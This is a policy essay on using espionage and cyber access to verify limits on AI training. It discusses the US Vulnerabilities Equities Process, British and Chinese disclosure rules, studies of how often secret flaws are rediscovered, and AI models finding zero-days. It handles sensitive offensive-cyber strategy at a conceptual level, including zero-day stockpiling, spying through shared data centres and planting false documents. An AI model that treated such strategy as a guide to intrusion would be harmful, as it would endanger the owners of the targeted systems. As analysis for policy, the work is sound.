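Hacking also seems unlikely to have helped. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, along with a paper describing how it trained V3. Anyone could read about the efficiency gains weeks before the markets reacted. If American agencies did miss the gains, they more likely had too few people looking or misjudged what they read. Yadlin and Siman-Tov describe a similar problem in Israel, where Iran's nuclear programme had drawn attention away from Syria's.

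### Poor proxies, speed and dispersal

In AI Frontiers, Arnold criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, arguing that states could not observe each other well enough for its threats of sabotage to deter them. A false positive might start an unnecessary conflict, and a false negative might let a rival gain a decisive lead. The argument also applies to a treaty, although it is easier for inspectors to check a fixed limit on training than for a government to guess who is ahead.

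Arnold first objects that chips, data centres and total computing power are poor proxies for AI progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, as they did for DeepSeek. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud service.

Inside access looks most useful against the objection that chip counts don't reveal a project's algorithms or what its chips are for. An agency that could read the project's design notes and test results would see the algorithms directly, and would probably learn whether the chips were for a cloud service. If it could get only into the purchasing department's systems, it would still be counting chips, though with better data.

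Speed is a harder problem. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could take effect before a rival notices it, and cites a scenario in which an AI system surpasses humans within "minutes, hours, or days". In the Syrian case, governments took months to act even with excellent evidence. Israel's prime minister saw the photographs on March 8, 2007, according to Makovsky. American officials learned of them in April, and their agencies were still qualifying their conclusions in mid-June. Israel struck in September, six months after the theft. That was fast enough for a reactor that had taken six years to build, but a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in little more than a day.

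Access could still provide early warning if the project needs new hardware, because someone has to order the chips and prepare the site months in advance. It would give much less warning of a new method that runs on computers the state already has. To detect one, the agency would need to be reading the right researchers' files at the right moment and have an analyst who understood them.

Arnold also argues that development will spread across many laboratories and sites, which strains any intelligence service's resources. This argument combines two situations that affect cyber access differently. If one project splits its training among 20 sites, those sites have to share code, schedules and model updates. A foothold in the office that coordinates them could reveal all 20, whereas an agency using satellites would have to find each one separately. Inside access may therefore work better than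 the other methods when a single project is dispersed. But if 20 laboratories work independently, a foothold in one reveals little about the others, and the agency has to break into each of them.

Arnold judged in 2025 that security at American laboratories was lax and that Chinese laboratories were probably much harder to infiltrate because of their ties to the state and the state's wide freedom to conduct counterintelligence at home. Chinese companies published many of their models, which gave foreign agencies some information without spying, but a government that wanted to keep a project secret would not allow its models to be published.

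### Isolated networks, planted files and lost access

A state that expects intruders would probably keep its training computers off the internet. In the accounts of the Syrian theft, the agents didn't have to break into a protected network, because an official had already taken the files outside one. Someone on an AI project might make the same kind of mistake, but an agency can't plan on it.

A covert training project can keep its test results and machine logs on a closed network, but suppliers, shippers and building contractors hold their own copies of purchase records, often on ordinary office systems. An agency that could not get into the closed network might still learn that a site existed and roughly how big it was, but not what the model could do.

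Rented computing capacity is less secure. Shah and Feldman (2026) note in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies often lease space in the same building, where someone with regular access could spy on a neighbour's machines without a complicated hack. Such spying might expose a training run that a company hides in commercial data centres abroad, but a government would have little reason to put its most secret project there.

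The monitored state might also discover the intrusion and leave it in place to feed the agency false documents. Arnold expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. Someone hiding a banned training run would want the files to look innocuous, perhaps with fake records showing that the cluster runs weather forecasts. A state that felt weak might instead exaggerate its progress to deter a rival from attacking.

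The match between the Syrian photographs and the satellite images was so persuasive because faking it would have required building a dummy reactor in the desert, which is much harder than forging a document. Photographs would reveal less about AI training, because a hall full of servers looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one. Analysts would have to compare quantities instead. They could check whether the number of chips in a stolen purchase order matches the number the factory shipped, or whether power draw rises when the project is scheduled to begin training.

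Access can also end without warning. The target might cut it off unknowingly by installing an update, replacing a computer or moving an employee to another job, or deliberately after finding the intruder. An agency that stops receiving data often can't tell which happened, or whether the project itself has ended. Even a short gap could matter, since a banned training run may take less than two weeks.

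### How much one finding should change the estimate

A simple calculation shows how these errors affect what a government should believe. Suppose it is investigating 1,000 suspicious sites, and 5% of them, or 50, are hiding a banned training run. Cyber access produces a positive finding at 80% of those 50 sites. It also produces one at 5% of the other 950, because of misread purchases, planted files or other mistakes. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has published real ones.

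The agency would flag 40 of the 50 guilty sites and about 48 of the 950 innocent ones. Only 40 of the roughly 88 flagged sites would be guilty, so a positive finding would raise the probability of guilt from 5% to about 46%. This is a large increase, but a government that acted on such findings would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A positive finding multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

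(1/19) × (0.80/0.05) = (1/19) × 16 ≈ 0.84, which is a probability of 46%.

A second, independent positive finding multiplies the odds by 16 again, to about 13.5 to 1, or 93%. If the first search finds nothing, the probability that the site is guilty falls to about 1%, because only 10 of the roughly 912 sites where a search finds nothing are guilty.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

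| Assumptions | After one positive | After one negative | After two independent positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 46% | 1.1% | 93% |
| False alarms at 1% | 81% | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| False alarms at 20% | 17% | 1.3% | 46% |
| Detection at 100% | 51% | 0% | 95% |
| Detection at 20% | 17% | 4.2% | 46% |
| Starting probability of 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 72% |

How much a negative finding lowers the probability of covert training depends mostly on the detection rate. If the agency would detect only one in five sites doing covert training, finding nothing lowers the probability from 5% to just 4.2%. The true rate could easily be that low against a state with isolated networks and good counterintelligence. The agency should therefore accompany any null result with an account of what it was able to see. The IAEA handled this well in 2011, when it reported that it could not assess the three other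 Syrian sites and did not clear them.

For a government deciding whether to accuse another state or act against it, the false-alarm rate matters most. Detecting every real case would raise the probability that a single positive finding is correct only from 46% to 51%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 81%. The false-alarm rate is also very hard to measure, because an agency rarely learns for certain that a suspicious site was not being used for covert training. The monitored state can also influence the rate by planting evidence.

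The 93% figure also assumes that a false alarm in the first finding does not make one in the second more likely. If both findings come from the same planted document, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 46%. The sources might instead be only partly connected, so that when the first gives a false alarm, the second has a 50% chance of giving one too. If detection stays at 80%, two positives would then give a probability of about 57%.

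Analysts in 2002 gave too much weight to reports that traced back to Curveball. The check on the Syrian photographs was much closer to independent, because the United States compared them with its own satellite images.

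## How do governments decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret?

A government trying to break into a well-guarded AI project would probably have to decide which zero-days to keep before it knew where the project was. The United States has published an unusual amount about how it makes these decisions, though much of it came out only after a scandal and a lawsuit.

### How the American process began

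During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could exploit a weakness in it without putting American companies at risk. Healey (2016) explains in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the internet ended this separation, because the United States and its rivals now use many of the same products. In the early 2000s, the NSA's director alone decided which flaws to keep secret.

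The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) grew out of a plan for offensive cyber capabilities that President George W. Bush ordered in 2008, and it took effect in February 2010. "Equities" are the competing interests that agencies have in a flaw. The process formally gave departments responsible for defence a vote, but agencies ignored it until 2013. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, as saying that the NSA reviewed its own discoveries but did not bring them to the National Security Council.

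In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government use zero-days only rarely and briefly. Obama adopted a policy of disclosure by default in January 2014, but kept it classified. Three months later, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites relied on. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years. The government denied this and, to support the denial, revealed that it had a process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities.

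Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, then listed nine questions to ask when an agency wants to keep a flaw. Six of them concern the danger:

- How widely do important systems use the product?
- How serious is the risk if nobody fixes the flaw?
- How much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do with it?
- Would the government notice if someone else used it?
- How likely is someone else to find it?
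- Can anyone fix it or limit the damage?

The other three questions are how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel wrote that a "huge stockpile" would not serve national security, but he rejected giving up zero-days altogether.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the documents and obtained a heavily redacted copy of the 2010 policy. In November 2017, the White House published a new charter. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), an official said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing vulnerabilities.

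### Who decides, and how quickly

The 2017 charter gives ten departments and agencies a seat on the Equities Review Board. The CIA and the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and US Cyber Command, have obvious uses for secret flaws. Commerce, Treasury and Energy mostly represent the industries these flaws endanger. Homeland Security and Justice have both interests because they protect networks and investigate crimes. The other members are the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. A National Security Council official chairs the board, and the NSA handles its paperwork.

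An agency that finds a zero-day submits it with a recommendation to keep or disclose it. The NSA's secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five days to say whether the decision would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes. After a vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the product's maker.

If the board votes to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the flaw again every year. Healey had complained in 2016 that an agency could keep a flaw secret forever after a single review. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also take partial measures, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

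The charter sorts the board's criteria into four groups:

- **Defence:** who uses the product, how easily an attacker could use the flaw, how much damage would follow, and whether users would install a fix.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** what the flaw would let the government do, and whether it has alternatives.
- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
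- **International relations:** how other countries would react.

The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it assigns no weights to the criteria. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

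An agency doesn't have to submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government on similar terms. It only has to report the exemption to the chair and tell the other members how many such flaws it has. Sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already have.

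In 2016, the FBI paid to use a tool that opened the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, but did not buy the right to know how the tool worked. Officials concluded that they therefore had nothing to review, which let the FBI avoid the process. An intelligence agency could avoid it in the same way by renting access to a foreign data centre from a private company.

### What the numbers show

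In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA could tell them, so the agency chose to keep fewer than 9% secret. But the percentage counts all flaws equally, so an agency could disclose ninety minor flaws, keep the nine most valuable, and report nearly the same figure. It also excludes products made and used only abroad, which may include some of the software at a hidden Chinese site.

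Press reports in 2016 gave a lower rate, with the government keeping about two of the roughly 100 flaws the White House reviewed in one year, probably 2015. Healey used this to estimate that the government had kept fewer than ten flaws a year since 2014, compared with dozens a year before. Healey estimated with "moderate confidence" that the whole stockpile was in the dozens, and thought it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60. Many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

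Healey's result depends heavily on how long a secret flaw stays useful. If a government adds flaws at a constant rate, its stockpile levels off at the number added each year times their average life in years. Healey assumed that half of unused flaws are lost within about a year, which implies an average life of 1.4 years. But a RAND study that Zetter cites found that flaws in one private seller's collection generally lasted seven years or more.

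| Flaws retained each year | Stockpile if each lasts 1.4 years | Stockpile if each lasts 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 30 | about 42 | 210 |

The lower row matches Healey's figure of dozens a year before 2014. The stockpile could have been several times larger than Healey thought, although one seller's collection may not be typical and agencies also lose flaws by using them.

The only official count covers fiscal year 2023. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process. Of these, 29 were new, and the other ten were flaws the board had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. If the board still kept fewer than ten flaws a year, those ten were more than it would normally keep in a year. Either it disclosed an unusual number of old flaws in 2023, or it had been keeping more than Healey estimated.

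The count does not include how many flaws the board reviewed or kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it. It also omits how long the board had held the ten and how many flaws bypassed the board. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers fixed. Congress had asked for that information, but the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The law requires public counts going back to 2018, but ODNI had released only the 2023 figures when Zetter wrote about them in early 2025. No later count appears to be public.

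### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its Equities Process in 2018. In a joint statement with its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), it acknowledged that it keeps some flaws secret. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain, describes the process. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw, and an Equity Board then brings in other departments where needed. A senior official, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* adds that GCHQ reviews every decision within twelve months.

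IPCO staff sat in on a board meeting in 2019, which gives Britain some outside scrutiny that the American charter does not provide. But SecurityWeek calls the two systems' principles "almost identical" and points out that only government agencies take part in either, so the public has no more say in Britain than in the United States. Britain has published few numbers, although GCHQ announced in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws so far that year. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, has published a similar framework.

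Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The same rule bars independent researchers from passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker. Its official purpose is to get flaws fixed, but the state also learns about flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and China has published no procedure limiting what its intelligence agencies may do with them.

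This complicates disclosure for other governments. If the NSA tells an American company about a flaw in a product that the company also sells in China, the company may have to inform the Chinese ministry within two days. A fix might take weeks, and until it is ready, the Chinese state could know about a flaw that American users can't repair.

### The dispute over disclosure

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who both worked on cybersecurity at Obama's National Security Council, wrote *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016). They thought the process was working well but feared that agencies would stop following it again, as they had after 2010. They wanted a presidential order to make the process binding, a ban on non-disclosure agreements with vulnerability sellers, and an annual public report on how many flaws agencies kept secret and for how long. They also wanted to move the secretariat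 from the NSA to Homeland Security and have inspectors general audit the decisions.

In *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) welcomed these proposals for more transparency, oversight and accountability. Civil liberties groups objected that nobody on the board represented the public. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that Americans still don't know how often agencies that exploit flaws outvote agencies that defend against them.

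The 2017 charter published the criteria and introduced yearly reviews, but it left the secretariat at the NSA and kept the exemption for non-disclosure agreements. A president can still change the process without new legislation, though Congress's intelligence committees must be told. *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (Wilson Thompson, 2021) argued that the government had not delivered the transparency it promised.

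Schwartz and Knake did not want agencies to stop keeping flaws secret, because they thought that would amount to ending signals intelligence. They proposed spending more on finding flaws, so that an agency would always have a replacement coming and could use each flaw for a short time before disclosing it.

In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), Aitel and Tait, the latter formerly of GCHQ, called using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it a "mindbogglingly terrible idea". By their account, an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, because turning it into a reliable tool is harder than finding it. Disclosure can also expose past spying. A careful target records its network traffic, so when the vendor publishes a fix, the target can search the recordings for earlier uses of the flaw and find the agency's hidden programs. If the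 agency was monitoring covert training, this could reveal which sites it had suspected.

They also doubted that disclosure does much to protect anyone. They saw no clear evidence that Russia and China were using the same zero-days as American agencies, and if they weren't, disclosing an American one would not disarm them. Most break-ins don't use zero-days, and removing one flaw from a program with hundreds makes little difference. They thought a proper review of hundreds of flaws a year would take thousands of experts, and preferred to set broad priorities, such as which agency has first claim on products common in Iran. CyberSecPolitics (2016) similarly doubted that any central body could know enough to judge individual flaws.

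Some former intelligence officials were more comfortable with the process. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, told Healey that the agency may once have leaned towards offence but had always taken the decision seriously. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, defended outside review as a check on the NSA's power and added that "we are not the smartest guys on the planet". Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied directly to Aitel and Tait and pointed out that the process exists to weigh interests besides intelligence.

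Aitel and Tait argue persuasively that disclosure harms active operations, and the critics' proposals do little to reduce that harm. Their argument that disclosure has little benefit is weaker. Each side hides its stockpile, so a lack of clear evidence that rivals hold the same flaws is weak evidence that they don't. Aitel and Tait's complaint that judging individual flaws is guesswork also applies to decisions to keep a flaw secret. If a flaw would let a rival into a few extremely valuable systems, fixing it could matter a great deal even if most hackers never needed it.

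The case for keeping a vulnerability secret depends heavily on who uses the affected product. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. Some used previously unknown flaws in Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, which many American companies relied on, and Healey judged that the NSA should have disclosed those flaws. Other tools worked on firewalls from TopSec, a Chinese company with few if any American customers, and Healey thought it reasonable to keep those flaws secret.

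### A flaw in shared software

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a program that most American AI companies use to assign jobs to the chips in their large computer clusters. Anyone who can reach the program over a network can use the flaw to see the jobs and copy their files. Suppose also that American intelligence suspects China of hiding a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and that a stolen invoice suggests the site runs the same program.

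The intelligence could be valuable because the list of jobs might be enough to establish that the site had broken a treaty limit, and the copied files might show what the model could do. But if the site keeps its cluster off the internet, the flaw is useless unless the agency has another way in. The board would also have to consider whether the agency could get the same information from an informant or chip records.

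On the defensive side, the same flaw would let a Chinese agency copy the parameters of an American company's best model. China would then not need to train a model of that quality in secret. By keeping the flaw secret to monitor covert training, the United States could let China obtain the kind of model it feared China would build.

The commercial and international criteria also favour disclosure. If AI companies learned that their own government had left them exposed, they might become less willing to share security information with it. Allies whose laboratories use the same program would have a similar grievance, and a treaty to limit AI would need their support.

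Aitel and Tait would disclose a flaw in software that Americans use often and adversaries rarely use. The TopSec flaws are in software that mainly adversaries use, so keeping them secret poses little risk to Americans. The decision is harder for cluster software that both sides use, because wider use increases both the benefit of keeping a flaw secret and the danger.

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *G* be the value of the intelligence if the access works, and *q* the chance that it works. Let *L* be the loss if a hostile state uses the flaw against American companies, and *p* the chance of that happening during a year of retention. Keeping the flaw for the year is worthwhile only if

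*qG* > *pL*, or *p* < *qG*/*L*.

Suppose the access has a 20% chance of working, and the theft of a leading American model would do five times as much harm as the intelligence would do good. Keeping the vulnerability secret is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of hostile use is below 0.20/5, or 4%. The numbers are invented, and the charter doesn't require this calculation. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

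| Assumptions | Retention pays if the yearly chance of hostile use is |
|---|---|
| As above | below 4% |
| Access has an 80% chance of working | below 16% |
| An informant already provides three-quarters of the intelligence | below 1% |
| A private warning halves the possible loss | below 8% |
| Few American systems use the program, so the loss is a tenth of the gain | any level |

The last row might describe a site that runs Chinese chips with Chinese management software, so the agency would want to know exactly what the site runs before asking to keep a flaw in a shared product secret. A stolen invoice would be weak evidence for that request, because keeping the flaw secret would leave the whole American AI industry exposed.

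The chance of hostile use is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It depends partly on how often different people find the same flaw. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that a surge of flaws found by AI requires changes to the American process.

The board can choose a middle course, such as the private warning in the fourth row. The NSA could advise American AI companies to block outside access to the program without telling them why. But the warning would have to reach thousands of engineers, and a sudden change at every large American company might reveal to a foreign agency which program to examine. The NSA could also watch for signs that someone else was using the flaw, but an intruder might already have copied a model by then, and fixing the flaw would not undo that.

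Using the flaw briefly and then disclosing it would limit the exposure, but this would work poorly against covert training. A banned run at this site could be over in twelve days. If an agency needs around two years to make full use of a flaw, it has to start long before it suspects a particular site. The board would then weigh a present danger to American companies against intelligence from a site that might not exist. At its yearly review, it could ask whether the agency had found such a site and whether the site ran the program.

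## How has AI changed the value of a secret vulnerability?

A government that keeps a vulnerability secret is betting that nobody else will find it. The best public evidence on how likely others are to find it comes from two studies published in 2017, when people still did most of the searching. AI models now find thousands of flaws, which makes a vulnerability harder to keep secret but may also make it easier to replace.

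### Two studies from before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Governments use many of the group's products, and some of its researchers had worked for governments, so the collection may resemble an intelligence agency's. The study excluded another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and blogs for signs that an outsider had published it.

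Outsiders found and published 0.87% of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years. Flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Those that the group had bought lasted only 1.4 years. Yet the American process has an exemption for non-disclosure agreements that lets agencies keep some purchased flaws without a review.

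The headline figures are also not fully consistent. If flaws disappear at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% disappear each year, more than twice the usually quoted 5.76%. The gap is probably partly because 5.76% is a median, which a few years with unusually many disappearances barely affect. The lifespan estimate also uses only the 127 exploits with good enough dates.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records to count how many of 2,679 serious flaws in four products had reports from at least two separate parties. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android, and 3.5% for OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures come from a revised version, which removed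 duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted two mistakes in the original version.

The two studies measured different things. Once a maker releases a fix, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came between the first report and the fix. For open-source software, that gap may be as short as a week. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The 12.7% is therefore not a true yearly rate and might have been higher if the flaws had stayed unfixed for longer.

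However, Herr and colleagues' data include many flaws that an intelligence agency wouldn't want. Ablon and Bogart's group picked flaws it could use. It may also have searched differently from outsiders, which could explain why they rarely found the same flaws. Automated testing tends to find different flaws than a skilled person reading code does.

Neither study could count cases in which a rival state found a flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the rate at which flaws become public doesn't quite measure what worries critics of retention. People in the trade also disagreed about the figures. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that flaws lasted about one year on average and three at most.

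### How quickly a stockpile decays

Let *h* be the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within a year. The chance that the flaw is still exclusive after *t* years is then

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

At Ablon and Bogart's median rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw has a 0.943³, or 84%, chance of staying secret for three years. An agency with 20 such flaws has a 69% chance of losing at least one within a year, because the chance that all 20 stay secret is 0.943²⁰, or 31%.

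| Yearly rediscovery rate | One flaw still exclusive after 3 years | At least one of 20 found within a year | Average number of the 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (median year) | 84% | 69% | 1.1 |
| 13.5% (implied by a 6.9-year life) | 65% | 94% | 2.7 |
| 20% (close to the Android figure) | 51% | 99% | 4 |
| 60% (illustrative) | 6% | almost 100% | 12 |

Finding one flaw makes finding another more likely, because researchers watch each other's work and search the parts of a program where others have found flaws. The third column leaves out this effect. An agency with 20 flaws in the same program might lose none in one year and half of them in the next, though the average number lost would stay the same.

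Even before AI, the uncertainty about *h* was large enough to change a decision. In the earlier cluster software example, keeping the flaw secret was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of hostile use was below 4%. If a hostile state finds and uses such flaws half as often as other people publish them, that chance is about 2.9% at a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, and the government should keep the flaw secret, but it is nearly 7% at a rate of 13.5%, and the government should disclose the flaw.

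### What AI has found

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that the model found thousands of zero-days in every major operating system and browser, some decades old.

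Raw counts like this exaggerate the number of useful flaws. Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings, but Joos (2026) reports that these led to only 126 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mozilla said that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, of which just three warranted their own entries, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The others may have been minor or hard to exploit, or Mozilla may have grouped them together. But if Mozilla fixes a Firefox flaw that an agency has kept secret, the agency loses it whether or not the flaw gets an entry.

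Monthly public disclosures also rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, by Google's count (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). In the same analysis, half of the flaws discovered by AI allow remote code execution (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). This lets an intruder run programs on someone else's machine from a distance, which is what a spy agency usually wants.

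### From finding to exploiting

Finding a flaw is the first step in an attack, and AI may not have improved every step equally. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Criminals and spies had made little visible use of flaws found with AI by mid-2026. The security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year and found confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. The Next Web reports that the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers used grew by 10%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

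Google's figures are less reassuring. It counted 141 flaws that were disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly pace was about two-thirds higher. Google attributed the increase mainly to attackers turning high-risk flaws into working tools more quickly, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after an update, which can reveal the flaw that was fixed. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. VulnCheck also found that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80.

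In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had seen with an AI-built zero-day exploit. Google said it might have stopped a large attack by finding the exploit first.

All these counts depend on someone noticing the attack, so they may miss an intelligence agency that uses a secret flaw carefully against a few targets.

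The figures may also be out of date, since VulnCheck's end in June and Google's in August. With newer models, building an exploit may take much less expert labour, though an agency would still need a way to reach the site's computers.

### Fixing flaws takes longer

Someone still has to fix each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install the fix. Microsoft's monthly update in June 2026 contained a record 206 fixes, and the July update contained 622, according to CyberScoop. Each update may break something, so large organisations often test updates before installing them.

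An emergency in October showed how disruptive a single case can be. News got out early that security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers nearly 70% of websites (Quintin, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers set up by a researcher, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

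In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) had predicted something like this in July. Healey expects AI to bring back a period when widespread flaws cause more incidents than deception does. In January 2003, Healey worked at an investment bank when a worm called SQL Slammer spread through a common flaw, and the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it installed the fix.

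The industry is trying to handle flaws faster. After the PHP emergency, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). From February 2027, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, will give makers 60 days before it publishes a flaw, and from January 2028 it will give them 30 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

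Shorter deadlines don't help people whose software no longer gets updates. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such software "immortal", because the maker will never fix them. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents an article by Melissa Hathaway, who warns that unsupported older systems are a growing risk and calls on governments and companies to coordinate repairs on a large scale. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, notes that AI can also help to write and install fixes. But a hospital may have to replace a scanner that runs on a discontinued operating system.

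The usual case for disclosure is weaker for an "immortal" flaw, meaning one that nobody will patch, because publishing it alerts attackers without leading to a fix. But secrecy does not protect a hospital that uses the affected system if an AI model can easily find the flaw. A government could instead warn the owners privately or help them pay for replacements.

### Will others find the same flaws?

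AI could greatly reduce the value of a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities if many people search the same software with similar models. A flaw that only a few specialists could have found in 2017 might now turn up in a routine scan. Ablon and Bogart suggested that public researchers rarely found the flaws private exploit developers held because the two groups looked in different places and used different techniques. Models that can test software automatically and reason about its code would narrow those differences.

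How quickly this happens depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox were a random sample of all its flaws. A particular secret flaw would have had a 10% chance of being in the sample if Firefox had 2,710 flaws, and a 50% chance if it had 542. Nobody knows the real total, and the sample was surely not random, since some flaws are much easier for a model to find than others.

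No published study appears to have measured rediscovery rates since AI took over much of the search for vulnerabilities. The 60% in the table is therefore only an illustration, and a government should not treat the rise in disclosures as a rediscovery rate. Disclosures could double because researchers are finding the agencies' secret flaws twice as often, or because they are finding thousands of minor bugs that no agency wanted.

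An agency could get better evidence by running widely available models on the products whose flaws it has stockpiled. If a model found one of the agency's secret flaws, the agency should assume that others could find it too, and disclose it. If the model missed the flaw, that would be mildly reassuring until the next model came out. The agency would have to run the test on its own computers, because using a commercial service could reveal which products it cared about.

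A vulnerability would probably stay secret longest in software that few outsiders can examine. Western researchers would pay little attention to a Chinese program for managing AI chips that is used only at Chinese sites. But China could search the program with its own models, and Hathaway describes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities as emerging in both countries.

### Could an agency find flaws when it needs them?

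If a model can find a new flaw in a few days, an agency may not need to stockpile flaws. It could disclose the ones it finds in peacetime, wait until it suspects a particular site, and then look for a new one in the software that site uses.

An agency would expose the public to much less risk if it found flaws when it needed them and disclosed them soon after, instead of stockpiling them. Suppose other people rediscover 20% of secret flaws each year. An agency that keeps 20 flaws for a year should expect others to find four of them. If it instead finds three flaws when it needs them and discloses them after 30 days, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that someone else finds any of them in that time. The agency would still be keeping vulnerabilities secret, but for weeks instead of years.

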